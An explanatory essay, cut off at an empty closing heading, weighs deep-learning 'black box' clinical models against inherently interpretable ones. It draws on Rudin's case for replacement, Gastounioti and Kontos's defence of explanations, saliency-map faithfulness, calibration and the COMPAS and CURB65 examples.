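# Should medicine abandon black-box AI for inherently interpretable models?

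## What black-box and interpretable models are, and what is in dispute

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now, or that some event, such as death, will follow within a given time. Doctors have used simple models, calculated by hand, for decades. Many newer ones are deep neural networks, which learn their own patterns from large collections of images or records. Such a network is called a black box because nobody can follow how it gets from an input, such as a chest X-ray, to a number. Most AI models in radiology are black boxes, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising physicians. The dispute is about whether medicine should keep using them, and under what conditions.

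### How a model learns to predict

Training starts with the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Reyes, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, give the example of a small regression model that estimates the likelihood of cancer from smoking status, age and family history. The developer chooses the form of the model before training. Typically, the model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and uses a formula to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

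A computer then fits the weights to patient data. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting probabilities with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. One common measure of mismatch is log-loss, which adds up, across all patients, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A patient who did have cancer adds about 0.1 to the total if the model put the risk at 90%, and 2.3 if it put the risk at 10%, so confident mistakes add the most. Training stops when further adjustments no longer help. The result is a handful of weights, each for a named factor. A doctor can compare the weight on smoking with the weight on age and judge whether the balance makes medical sense.

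A deep network learns by much the same routine, but its form is very different. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the brightness of pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer produces a probability. To train the network, a computer works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this many times, often for millions of weights.

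All of this arithmetic can be inspected. Reyes and colleagues note that a person could in theory understand every computation in a deep network, though not in practice. A weight deep in the network does not correspond to anything we can name. It multiplies the output of another neuron, which is itself a mixture of mixtures of pixels, and its effect depends on the outputs of thousands of other neurons. A person who read the weights one by one would not get an explanation of the whole network short enough to hold in mind.

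### Two kinds of black box, and what counts as readable

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin's main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate the risk of re-offending. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Publication is enough to make a short, secret risk score readable, but a deep network remains a black box even after its weights are published and outsiders can run and probe it.

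Rudin describes an inherently interpretable model as one that is "constrained in model form" so that people can make sense of it. The constraint might limit the number of variables, prevent the estimated risk from falling as a given measurement rises, or require each variable to contribute separately to the total. Rudin acknowledges that no single definition fits every field and that interpretability is a spectrum, from models in which a reader can see how all the variables work together to models that are only lightly constrained.

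The type of model therefore does not determine whether people can understand it. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a guide for cancer clinicians, rates the interpretability of logistic regression as high, of random forests (large collections of decision trees) as low, and of the convolutional networks that read images as very low. This ordering is roughly right, but Reyes and colleagues warn that a linear model with thousands of parameters can also be hard to understand, as can a small model whose inputs are themselves inscrutable. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and a regression on 3,000 genes far exceeds that limit.

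### One patient and two models

Pneumonia offers a case in which both sorts of model assessed the same man. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends that hospital doctors use a score called CURB65 alongside their own judgement. An adult with pneumonia gets one point for each of the following:

- confusion
- blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol per litre
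- a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute
- low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic)
- age 65 or over

A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of death under 3%, a total of 2 means 3% to 15%, and anything from 3 to 5 means more than 15%.

The patient was 69 and scored 4, which put him in the high-risk band. One point was for his age, and he must have met three of the other four criteria. Anyone with his chart can see which three and dispute them. If one was confusion, and his doctor knew it came from long-standing dementia rather than the infection, the doctor could remove that point and see that the new total of 3 still meant high risk. The score needs no further explanation because the list of points is the whole computation.

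Changi Kim, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in Korea had trained a deep network to predict death within 30 days from the chest X-ray alone. Imaging Technology News (2023) published the man's images with the network's estimate of his risk, 9%. The estimate came without reasons, so the researchers added a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces after training. They used a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions said to have driven the prediction. Their method, Grad-CAM, takes a late layer of the network, works out how strongly the output depends on each pattern the layer detects, and colours the image according to where the influential patterns appear.

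The man's pneumonia was in the lower part of his right lung, but the map highlighted a separate area over his heart and liver. The network may have detected something about the heart that is relevant to survival, or it may have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease. The map can't be used to tell which, because it shows a location but not how the network used the information there.

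The map may also be wrong about which part of the image the model relied on. The 2026 imaging review distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects, and a map centred on the infected lung would have been more plausible than this one. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A map can be faithful but look absurd because the model relies on something odd, or it can highlight the lesion but have little to do with the computation. A doctor looking at the map can judge only its plausibility. CURB65 does not have this problem because there is no second method whose output could differ from the model.

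The man recovered and was alive 14 months later. Most people survive whether their risk of death is 9% or 20%, so his outcome alone is almost no evidence of which estimate was better, and comparing models requires outcomes from many patients.

### How researchers measure performance

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the standard performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. To calculate sensitivity and specificity, they counted an estimate of 10% or more as positive.

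| Term | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sick patients whom the test flags | 414 of 434 women with cancer, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the test clears | 296 of 460 women with benign tumours, or 64% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 0.91, so the woman with cancer got the higher estimate in about 91 of 100 such pairs |
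| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match observed frequencies | 434 cancers where the estimates added up to about 353, so 23% more than predicted |
| External validation | Testing on patients from places or times the model was not built on | Built on 5,909 patients recruited from 1999 to 2012, tested on 894 recruited from 2015 to 2019 |

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. Raising it clears more healthy women but misses more cancers. Van Calster and colleagues insist that choosing the cut-off is a medical decision, because a 10% cut-off means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that removes a cancer.

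AUC needs no cut-off, but it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If someone divided every ADNEX estimate by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, yet no woman would reach the 10% cut-off and every cancer would go untreated. Calibration therefore needs its own check, which a readable model can fail as easily as an opaque one. In *Early identification of severe community-acquired pneumonia*, a retrospective study that scored 1,311 patients with CURB65, 39 of the 460 who scored 0 or 1 (8.5%) died within 30 days, against the "less than 3%" in the guideline. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, reports that the Korean network was also poorly calibrated when its developers tried it on patients from other hospitals.

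The network was better than the score at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones (discrimination). Its developers built it on 7,105 patients from one hospital, and Imaging Technology News gives its AUC in later patients and at two other hospitals as 0.77 to 0.80. With cut-offs set for equal sensitivity, its specificity was 61% to 69%, against 44% to 58% for CURB65, so it raised fewer false alarms while predicting the same share of deaths. This is weak evidence that readability makes a model less accurate, because the network used an X-ray while CURB65 used five bedside facts, and CURB65 is a very short score. Doctors can also use both. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the two together had a higher AUC than CURB65 alone in two of the test groups.

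External validation matters because models tend to perform best on the data they were trained on. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using records from a large trauma trial. They repeatedly fitted a regression to samples of different sizes, using four real predictors of death and ten columns of pure noise. A model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples, and scored on those same samples, had AUCs from 0.7 to almost 1.

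Differences in equipment can similarly reduce a model's performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a prostate MRI project across 13 European centres in which AUC fell by 0.05 on average when a model was given scans from a different manufacturer's equipment or a different protocol. Shortcuts are harder to spot because they can inflate the AUC. The same review cites models for detecting collapsed lung that had learned to recognise the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model scores well when the test patients have drains, but fails on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

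### The three positions

One camp would replace black boxes with inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Rudin's paper is a leading statement of this view, which depends on three claims. The first is that developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box for the same task. The opposing belief, that making a model interpretable reduces its predictive accuracy, is called the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary, Borra and colleagues treat it as fundamental, and the imaging review calls it "increasingly contested". The second claim is that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful often enough to mislead, since otherwise a black box with a good explanation would serve as well. The third is that people who can see how a model works will catch mistakes that would otherwise reach patients.

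Others would keep the black boxes and explain them. Reyes and colleagues expect explanation methods to help with auditing and to build trust among radiologists. HealthExec's *Interpretability of radiological AI deemed essential for clinical adoption* reported that Aimilia Gastounioti and Despina Kontos, in a commentary the same year, suggested interpretability may not be essential but can speed adoption. This position holds only if deep networks outperform interpretable models on some tasks by a margin that matters to patients. The explanations must also be faithful enough to reveal when a network is relying on the wrong thing, and they must improve clinical decisions, not just make doctors more confident. A persuasive heat map could in principle worsen over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

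The remaining position, which the philosopher Alex John London has argued for, bases trust on clinical testing alone. *AI Transparency* (2021), an article in the American radiologists' magazine ACR Bulletin, observed that medicine already commonly uses many black boxes. This position depends little on whether explanations are faithful. It depends on whether testing finds dangerous failures, including shortcuts, before they affect patients, and whether good results last when the scanners, patients or treatments change. The same article noted that developers typically validate an AI tool for one decision, in one population and setting, at one point in time. Collins and colleagues go further and hold that no model can ever be proven always valid. The position therefore requires testing to continue after a hospital adopts a model, and clinicians to be able to use its advice safely without knowing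 the reasons behind it.

These views partly overlap. Everyone supports testing, and someone who trusts only test results has no objection to an interpretable model that passes. The sharpest conflict is over accuracy. If an interpretable model matches the black box on some task, there is little reason to keep the black box and explain it. If the interpretable model is much less accurate, insisting on it means more missed diagnoses or more false alarms. The answer may also depend on the kind of data. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of named and meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. Rudin is more guarded about images, granting that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define for them, and maintaining only that developers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

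## Gastounioti and Kontos's argument for building trust in deep learning

On 27 May 2020, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the review by Reyes and colleagues alongside a commentary on it by Aimilia Gastounioti and Despina Kontos, of the radiology department at the University of Pennsylvania. *Is It Time to Get Rid of Black Boxes and Cultivate Trust in AI?* proposes keeping deep networks and making them less opaque by adding explanations to their predictions, though its title suggests removing them from the clinic. The press coverage confused this slightly, because a HealthExec headline said interpretability was "deemed essential" and the article beneath it did not support that.

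### The argument in steps

Gastounioti and Kontos address a fair question: if a model performs well, why not trust it and ignore its reasons? They answer roughly as follows.

1. The more a mistake would cost, the more people need to understand a prediction. Their example is a model that estimates the risk of malignancy from a screening mammogram, where an error can mean a missed cancer or needless tests for a healthy woman.
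2. When the model is wrong, an explanation helps people find the cause and "delivers a direction for how to fix it".
3. When the model is right, an explanation helps people check that confounding or bias did not produce the right answer.
4. Radiologists and patients find it easier to trust a model that explains its decisions, "including its failures", than a black box.
5. Trust and checking together bring useful deep-learning tools into routine practice sooner.

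High stakes alone don't create a need for explanation. A wrong potassium reading from a laboratory machine can kill a patient, but doctors rarely ask for an explanation of the reading because chemists understand how the measurement works. Reyes and colleagues take a fuller criterion from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who hold that interpretability is unnecessary if errors have no serious consequences or if the problem is already well understood. Radiology often meets neither condition, because a wrong diagnosis can do severe harm and even experts misread scans.

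Reyes and colleagues recount the case that best supports checking correct predictions. John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, and used saliency maps to see which regions affected its predictions. They found that such a network can learn to recognise the hospital or the scanner from irrelevant features, such as metal tokens that staff place in the frame. Those features help to predict pneumonia because patients scanned at the bedside had it more often than others.

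Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 patients have bedside scans and that 30% of those 200 have pneumonia, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that detected only the type of scanner would have an AUC of 0.72. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would give a similar AUC and so would not reveal the problem. A heat map with a bright spot on a metal token would reveal it immediately, and the developers could then mask the token and retrain the model.

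But the map works here because a metal token is obviously not a lung. The chest drains in the previous section are a harder case, because a drain sits inside the chest on the side of the collapsed lung. A map that highlights the drain could look just like one from a network that had found the collapse. Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they describe typically need a radiologist to judge whether the explanation makes sense, which makes the check partly subjective. The radiologist will tend to catch shortcuts that look absurd but miss those that look medically plausible, and could also reject a network that had found a real sign of disease nobody had described before.

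Gastounioti and Kontos also hope that explaining a correct prediction will help in "making sure that causal relationships are picked up". But an explanation can at best show which features a network used. We need evidence about patients to learn whether those features cause the disease, result from it or merely tend to accompany it, and even a perfect account of the network would not provide that evidence.

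### What the review wanted explanations for

Reyes and colleagues listed more uses for explanation methods, many of them for people other than the doctor who reads the scan. One such person is the auditor, who is independent of the developer and checks whether a product meets the relevant standards and regulations. Reyes and colleagues suggest that auditors use explanation methods alongside benchmark tests.

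Explanations can also help with quality assurance. A brain MRI examination usually includes several sequences, which are scanner settings that bring out different properties of the tissue. If an explanation shows that a model depends mostly on one sequence, the hospital knows to be careful about changing its settings. Developers can also look for faults in the training data with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given training image were missing or slightly different. An image with an unexpectedly large influence may have the wrong label. Developers who keep retraining a model on new data can use explanations to check that an apparent improvement doesn't come from a new bias.

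On regulation, Gastounioti and Kontos pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was working on a framework for medical AI, and to the European data protection law, which they took to require a "right to explanation". They also repeated a question from a joint statement by radiology societies about how much of a product's inner workings a radiologist should have to assess before using it on patients. In answer, they wanted enough information for the task at hand and did not expect anyone to understand every part of the system.

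Lastly, they expected explanations to speed up adoption by increasing experts' trust, and also to reduce automation bias, in which people overlook an AI system's failures or accept its decision despite evidence against it. These goals conflict because doctors who trust a tool more will follow it more often, while reducing automation bias requires them to follow it less often when it is wrong. An explanation can do both only if it makes doctors more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice.

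The uses also differ in how much depends on a single explanation. A developer or auditor can compute explanations for many images, notice a pattern, and test it by covering the suspect feature and running the model again. A radiologist has only one patient's map and a few minutes to judge it. Researchers with time to investigate made the pneumonia finding, so it is good evidence that explanations can help people find faults in a model before patients depend on it, but much weaker evidence that they help a doctor make a decision about a particular scan.

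### Two facts the argument needs

All of this assumes that explanations are faithful. If a map highlights regions that had little to do with the prediction, developers will try to fix the wrong thing after an error, and they will miss a model's bias when the map for a correct prediction looks reassuring. Trust may still rise if the map looks sensible. Reyes and colleagues recognized this danger and wrote that people must first be able to trust the explanation methods themselves.

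There is reason to doubt that they can. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that heat maps did worse than human clinicians. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, this was true of every saliency technique the researchers tried, and one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". A comparison with clinicians tests plausibility more directly than faithfulness, since a network may have used a region that no clinician would mark. Either way, a doctor could not rely on the map to confirm that the network had found the disease.

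The argument also depends on explanations improving doctors' decisions. In another example with invented numbers, a doctor and a model disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a cancer. The model is right on 70 and the doctor on the other 30. The table compares three ways the doctor might respond to these disagreements.

| | Doctor adopts the model's answer when it is right | Doctor adopts it when it is wrong | Correct final answers |
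|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 35 + 15 = 50 |
| Explanation that raises trust in all advice | 80% | 80% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| Explanation that helps to tell good advice from bad | 80% | 30% | 56 + 21 = 77 |

The explanation that raises trust in all of the model's advice increases the total number of correct answers, but the doctor also adopts 24 wrong answers instead of 15. It helps only because the model is right in most of its disagreements with the doctor. If the model were right on 40 of the 100 scans, the same rise in trust would reduce the doctor's correct answers from 50 to 44. Even with the better model, a doctor who can't tell which advice to refuse can't get more than the 70 correct answers that come from letting the model decide every case.

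Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network misclassifies a harmless cyst as cancer, and a faithful heat map shows that the network relied on the cyst. The location makes medical sense, so a radiologist may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Early evidence on reliance is mixed. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI advice impaired radiologists at every level of expertise, even though the interface could display a heat map. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covered breast imaging research in which explanations helped less experienced readers more, but its full headline warns that AI can make an error "more persuasive". The researchers' suggestions included having radiologists read the scan and record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. This workflow change would also work for a black box that gives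 no explanation.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Gastounioti and Kontos claim that people find it easier to trust a model that explains itself. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the model deserves their trust. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a viewpoint from an interdisciplinary expert workshop, points out that scientific writing often uses "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. Trust is an attitude that a doctor or patient has towards a model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model and roughly means that it does what people rely on it to do.

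The philosophical paper *In AI We Trust* analyses trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, and this trust includes A's confidence that B will do X. Unless X is specified, "trust in AI" is too vague for anyone to say whether a model deserves it. For example, a radiologist might reasonably trust a network to rank mammograms by how suspicious they look, which requires only a good AUC, but not to give a woman her percentage risk, which requires good calibration.

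Trust and trustworthiness can change separately. A more attractive display may raise doctors' trust in a network without altering its predictions, and an update may make the network worse without anybody noticing. Adding a post-hoc explanation is like improving the display, because it leaves the network's predictions, and therefore its sensitivity, specificity and calibration, unchanged. The explanation makes care safer only if it leads a developer to repair the network, an auditor to reject it, or a doctor to overrule it.

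The most valuable words in the commentary may be "including its failures", because a good explanation of a bad prediction should make the doctor trust that prediction less. If a hospital tested an explanation method and found only that trust and uptake had risen, it would not know whether the method had helped anyone. It would need to know whether doctors had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

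People can also come to trust a technology without an explanation of how it works. Those with a new pacemaker may check their pulse by hand at first, then stop once the device has worked reliably, and few of them learn how it works. Radiologists have adopted AI in a similar way. Eliot Siegel, chief of radiology at VA Maryland Healthcare, told Radiology Today's *Inside the Algorithm* that he was not aware of any FDA-cleared algorithm that showed how it reached its diagnosis, although radiologists were already using such products. This fits Gastounioti and Kontos's concession that interpretability may not be essential, but it weakens the case that explanations are the way to get deep learning adopted.

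Some philosophers go further and argue that reliability is what justifies trust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises one such view, computational reliabilism, on which researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is correct most of the time. On this view, transparency may contribute to trust but cannot justify it alone. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies that explanation is the main tool against losing control of AI, a danger that rigorous clinical validation cannot prevent by itself. The reply has some force, because a reliable process still fails sometimes, and a doctor cannot tell from its overall success rate whether it has failed for a particular patient. An explanation might reveal the failure, but only if it is faithful to how the system produced its result and the doctor can recognise the failure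 from it.

### The comparison they left out

Every step of the argument compares a deep network with explanations to one without. In HealthExec's account of the commentary, Gastounioti and Kontos never ask whether an inherently interpretable model could do the same job. Reyes and colleagues come a little closer to that question by listing the balance between performance and interpretability among the things researchers should consider. But most of their review covers methods for explaining models that are already complex, even though Rudin had already been arguing for two years that medicine should replace such models.

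This is a gap in their argument, because their reasons for explaining a network are also reasons for using a model that needs no separate explanation. For instance, a developer looking for a confounder in a score like CURB65 can read the list of variables. The argument therefore also depends on readable models being less accurate than networks. That was a natural assumption for mammograms in 2020, since the input is millions of pixels and the signs of cancer can be faint.

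## The case for replacing black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, set out the case for interpretable models in a 2018 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published as an article in 2019. Rudin makes five main claims:

- Making a model readable does not necessarily cost accuracy.
- No readable explanation can match a black box completely.
- An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, so nobody can trust it for the patient at hand.
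- People struggle to combine a black box's output with facts outside its data.
- Long lists of inputs invite mistakes.

Logic alone can establish that no readable explanation is complete. The other claims need evidence, and much of Rudin's comes from criminal justice.

### Why a readable model might be just as accurate

Rudin denies only that the trade-off is necessary. One task on which a readable model does as well as the alternatives is enough to prove that, and predicting re-offending seems to be one. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial risk score, and Rudin reports that standard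 machine-learning methods did about equally well. A separate 2018 study, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, also matched COMPAS with a simple linear formula.

A hospital needs to know whether a good readable model exists for its own task. Rudin gives a reason to expect that one often will. Every dataset has what Rudin calls a Rashomon set, which contains every possible model whose accuracy is close to the best anyone has achieved. This set can be large because finite data may not settle which of many different models is right. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, since very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data.

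This argument is about what is likely, so a large Rashomon set could still contain no interpretable models. The argument is weakest for medical images. Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw pixels, so the usual sign of a large Rashomon set, similar performance across algorithms, is missing there.

Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions, and starting again. This is a good reason to build a readable model during development but a weaker reason to deploy one, because the team could have used a readable model to clean the data and then trained a black box on the result.

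### What an explanation has to leave out

Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model meant to reproduce the behaviour of the first. If people could read the second model and it matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. A readable explanation of an unreadable model must therefore differ from it somewhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which takes the opposite side, accepts this point and notes that a completely accurate explanation would be just as opaque as the model.

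Rudin's summary, "Explanations must be wrong", goes too far. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a doctor reruns a model with a patient's age changed from 70 to 50, and the estimated risk stays at 12%. The doctor can truthfully say that this change made no difference, but learns very little about the model from it. Rudin's argument holds for explanations that are meant to stand in for the whole model.

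If an explanation model gives the same answer as the black box for 90% of patients, anyone can find the other 10% by running both models and seeing where they disagree. But an explanation can agree this often and still be useless. If a network flags 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, an "explanation" that calls everybody low-risk agrees with it 90% of the time but fails for all 100 flagged patients, the ones the doctor would ask about.

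More seriously, two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula, found that race had a significant weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the real formula. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests. If COMPAS treated age linearly, as its documentation indicated, those scores would have formed a straight line. Instead, the lowest general score fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 per year after 50.

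A linear model fitted to a curved effect of age makes systematic errors at particular ages. If one racial group is younger on average, the linear model can reduce those errors by giving race a weight, even when the model it approximates ignores race. After subtracting the curved effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, but they could not confirm this because its formula is secret. In medicine, an explanation could similarly attribute a patient's risk to a drug when the network had used the disease that the drug treats.

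### Whether an imperfect explanation is worthless

Contrary to Rudin's argument, we may be able to trust a black box even if we can't trust the explanation of it, since a hospital could have good test results for the network and a poor explanation. Such an explanation can still be useful. Rudin says that "even an explainable model" would have exposed the X-ray network that had learned to recognise the type of scanner. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, likewise acknowledge that an explanation sometimes shows that a network was using the wrong part of an image.

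Explanations are better for finding faulty networks than for confirming that a network is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 networks rely on a shortcut, and a rough explanation method flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Developers can test all 20 flagged networks by masking the suspicious feature, and will find 12 faulty networks that they might otherwise have missed. Checking a false alarm only takes some time. But 8 of the 80 unflagged networks are also faulty, so a reassuring explanation is poor evidence that a network is safe.

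Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to Rudin more directly. They point out that scientists learn from models that are literally false, and they cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They also observe that medicine relies on human experts even though the reasons experts give often do not match how they reached a judgement. Critics may therefore be applying a double standard, but the comparison with experts is not evidence that unfaithful explanations help patients.

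The comparison with science is better, but conditional. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* holds that simplified explanations keep their value if users remain aware of where the explanations depart from the truth. An engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows when that will matter, but a doctor looking at an explanation for one patient usually doesn't know when its simplifications will matter.

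Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, formalized this worry for tabular data. They start with every model the black box could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction for one patient rules out the models that would have predicted something else, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for a sample of other patients.

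They prove that several popular methods fail this test when the model could be arbitrarily complex. One method reports the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. If a model gives the right prediction for the first patient, somebody could alter it in a tiny region around that patient to give it the right gradient too, without changing its predictions for a finite list of other patients. The gradient therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions for those other patients. SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, fails in a similar way for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative if the user knows certain limits on the model, such as that the tree is shallow or that the gradient can't change quickly.

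This supports Rudin on decisions about individual patients, where Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations are a real problem. They think the problem may be smaller when developers are debugging, which fits the example of the 100 networks. Their result also allows a compromise that Rudin doesn't discuss. Developers could make some black boxes easier to explain by making their gradients change slowly, even though the functions might still be far too complicated to interpret.

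Interpretable models need checking too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that many designs presented as inherently interpretable later turned out not to give faithful explanations. A short score like CURB-65 doesn't have this problem, but a neural network with an interpretable layer might.

### Facts outside the data

The COMPAS risk score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to combine the two. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, explain why this is hard. A judge who doesn't know how many points the defendant got for age or past arrests can't tell how much weight to give a new fact, such as the defendant joining a drug treatment programme. The judge can ignore the score, which leaves the decision to human discretion, or more or less follow it, in which case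 a supposedly advisory score determines the decision.

This applies well to medicine, since doctors often know things about a patient that aren't among a model's inputs. With CURB65, the doctor can subtract the point for a finding that has a cause other than pneumonia. If a black box estimates the risk of sepsis, and the doctor knows that the patient's fast heartbeat comes from an inhaler, the doctor can't tell from the estimate alone how much to subtract.

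The doctor could partly solve this problem by rerunning the model with a normal heart rate, if the software allows it. Researchers can also fit a small formula that combines a network's output with other measurements, if enough patients have them on record. Neither remedy helps with an unusual fact that no database contains. Even so, Rudin supports this claim by reasoning, and only an experiment could show whether doctors adjust readable scores well, since some might make a good score worse.

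### The typing-error example

Staff enter the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 130 entries are right is 0.99^130, or about 27%, so about 73% of surveys would contain at least one mistake. Rudin gives a more cautious figure of more than one survey in two.

The 1% rate is an assumption, and 130 is too many inputs for the risk score itself. In their 2020 paper, Rudin and colleagues agreed that the score for violent re-offending uses at most 26 of the 137 items that COMPAS collects. COMPAS's owner, equivant, put the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six in its *Official Response to Science Advances* and explained that most of the other items concern a defendant's needs. The two counts may differ partly because, in its guide, the company counts a subscale as one term even when it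 combines several answers.

| Inputs that affect the score | Where the number comes from | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Rudin's example | 73% |
| 26 | Rudin and colleagues, for the violence score | 23% |
| 6 | equivant | 6% |
| 5 | The criteria in CURB65 | 5% |

An input error doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In a model with many small weights, one error may hardly change the total, whereas one wrong tick in CURB65 always moves the score by a full point. Rudin's stronger point is that mistakes are easier to find in a simple, public model. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS research, describes the case of a Mr Rodríguez, who lost his chance of parole because of an erroneous entry. But publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anybody will check it. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that similar mistakes have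 affected transparent scores, and that at least one led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail.

The calculation applies to models that use health records, but not to X-ray networks, because people don't enter pixels by hand. Rudin and Carlson warn that a single wrong prescription in a record can significantly affect predictions. With 300 inputs and the same error rate, about 95% of patients would have at least one wrong entry. The calculation doesn't show how often such errors change a patient's treatment, which would have to be measured.

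COMPAS is also a black box mainly because it is secret, so the example supports disclosure more than it supports giving up deep learning. If a hospital can see a network's inputs, it can correct a wrong prescription among them and run the network again without understanding how the network works. Tracing a strange prediction back to the wrong prescription would be much harder.

### Do black boxes fail silently?

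Mangalam and Kiyono make a related argument about medicine in *Stop comparing spells* (July 2026). They complain that researchers compare methods by their scores, like competing spells, without asking what each method measures or why it works. They want medicine to preserve mechanistic reasoning, which means asking whether a model reflects a real biological process or only a pattern in the data.

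They distinguish this from interpretability, since people can read a formula that gets the biology wrong. Their example is the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that doctors use to assess the risk of dangerous rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. At 100 beats per minute, a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 by Bazett's formula and 427 by Fridericia's. A common upper limit for men is 450, so the choice of formula could change the diagnosis. Deciding which formula is better requires evidence from patients, even though anyone can read both and see where they differ.

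Mangalam and Kiyono also hold that black boxes "fail silently", so that nobody sees the failure until it causes harm. They give no citation, and the cases they describe elsewhere only partly support the claim. One is an algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their need for it. A readable model with the same target could have had the same bias, although a clear description of the target would have helped people notice it. They also cite a study as showing that most COVID-19 prediction models failed outside their original settings, but the study in their reference list tested a proprietary sepsis model.

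Readable models can also fail without anyone noticing. Researchers discovered by counting deaths that CURB65 understated the risk for low-scoring patients, which doctors could not have known from reading its criteria. Reading a model can reveal some faults before they harm anyone, and it makes the cause of a known failure easier to find, but somebody still has to compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

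### When a black box would be allowed

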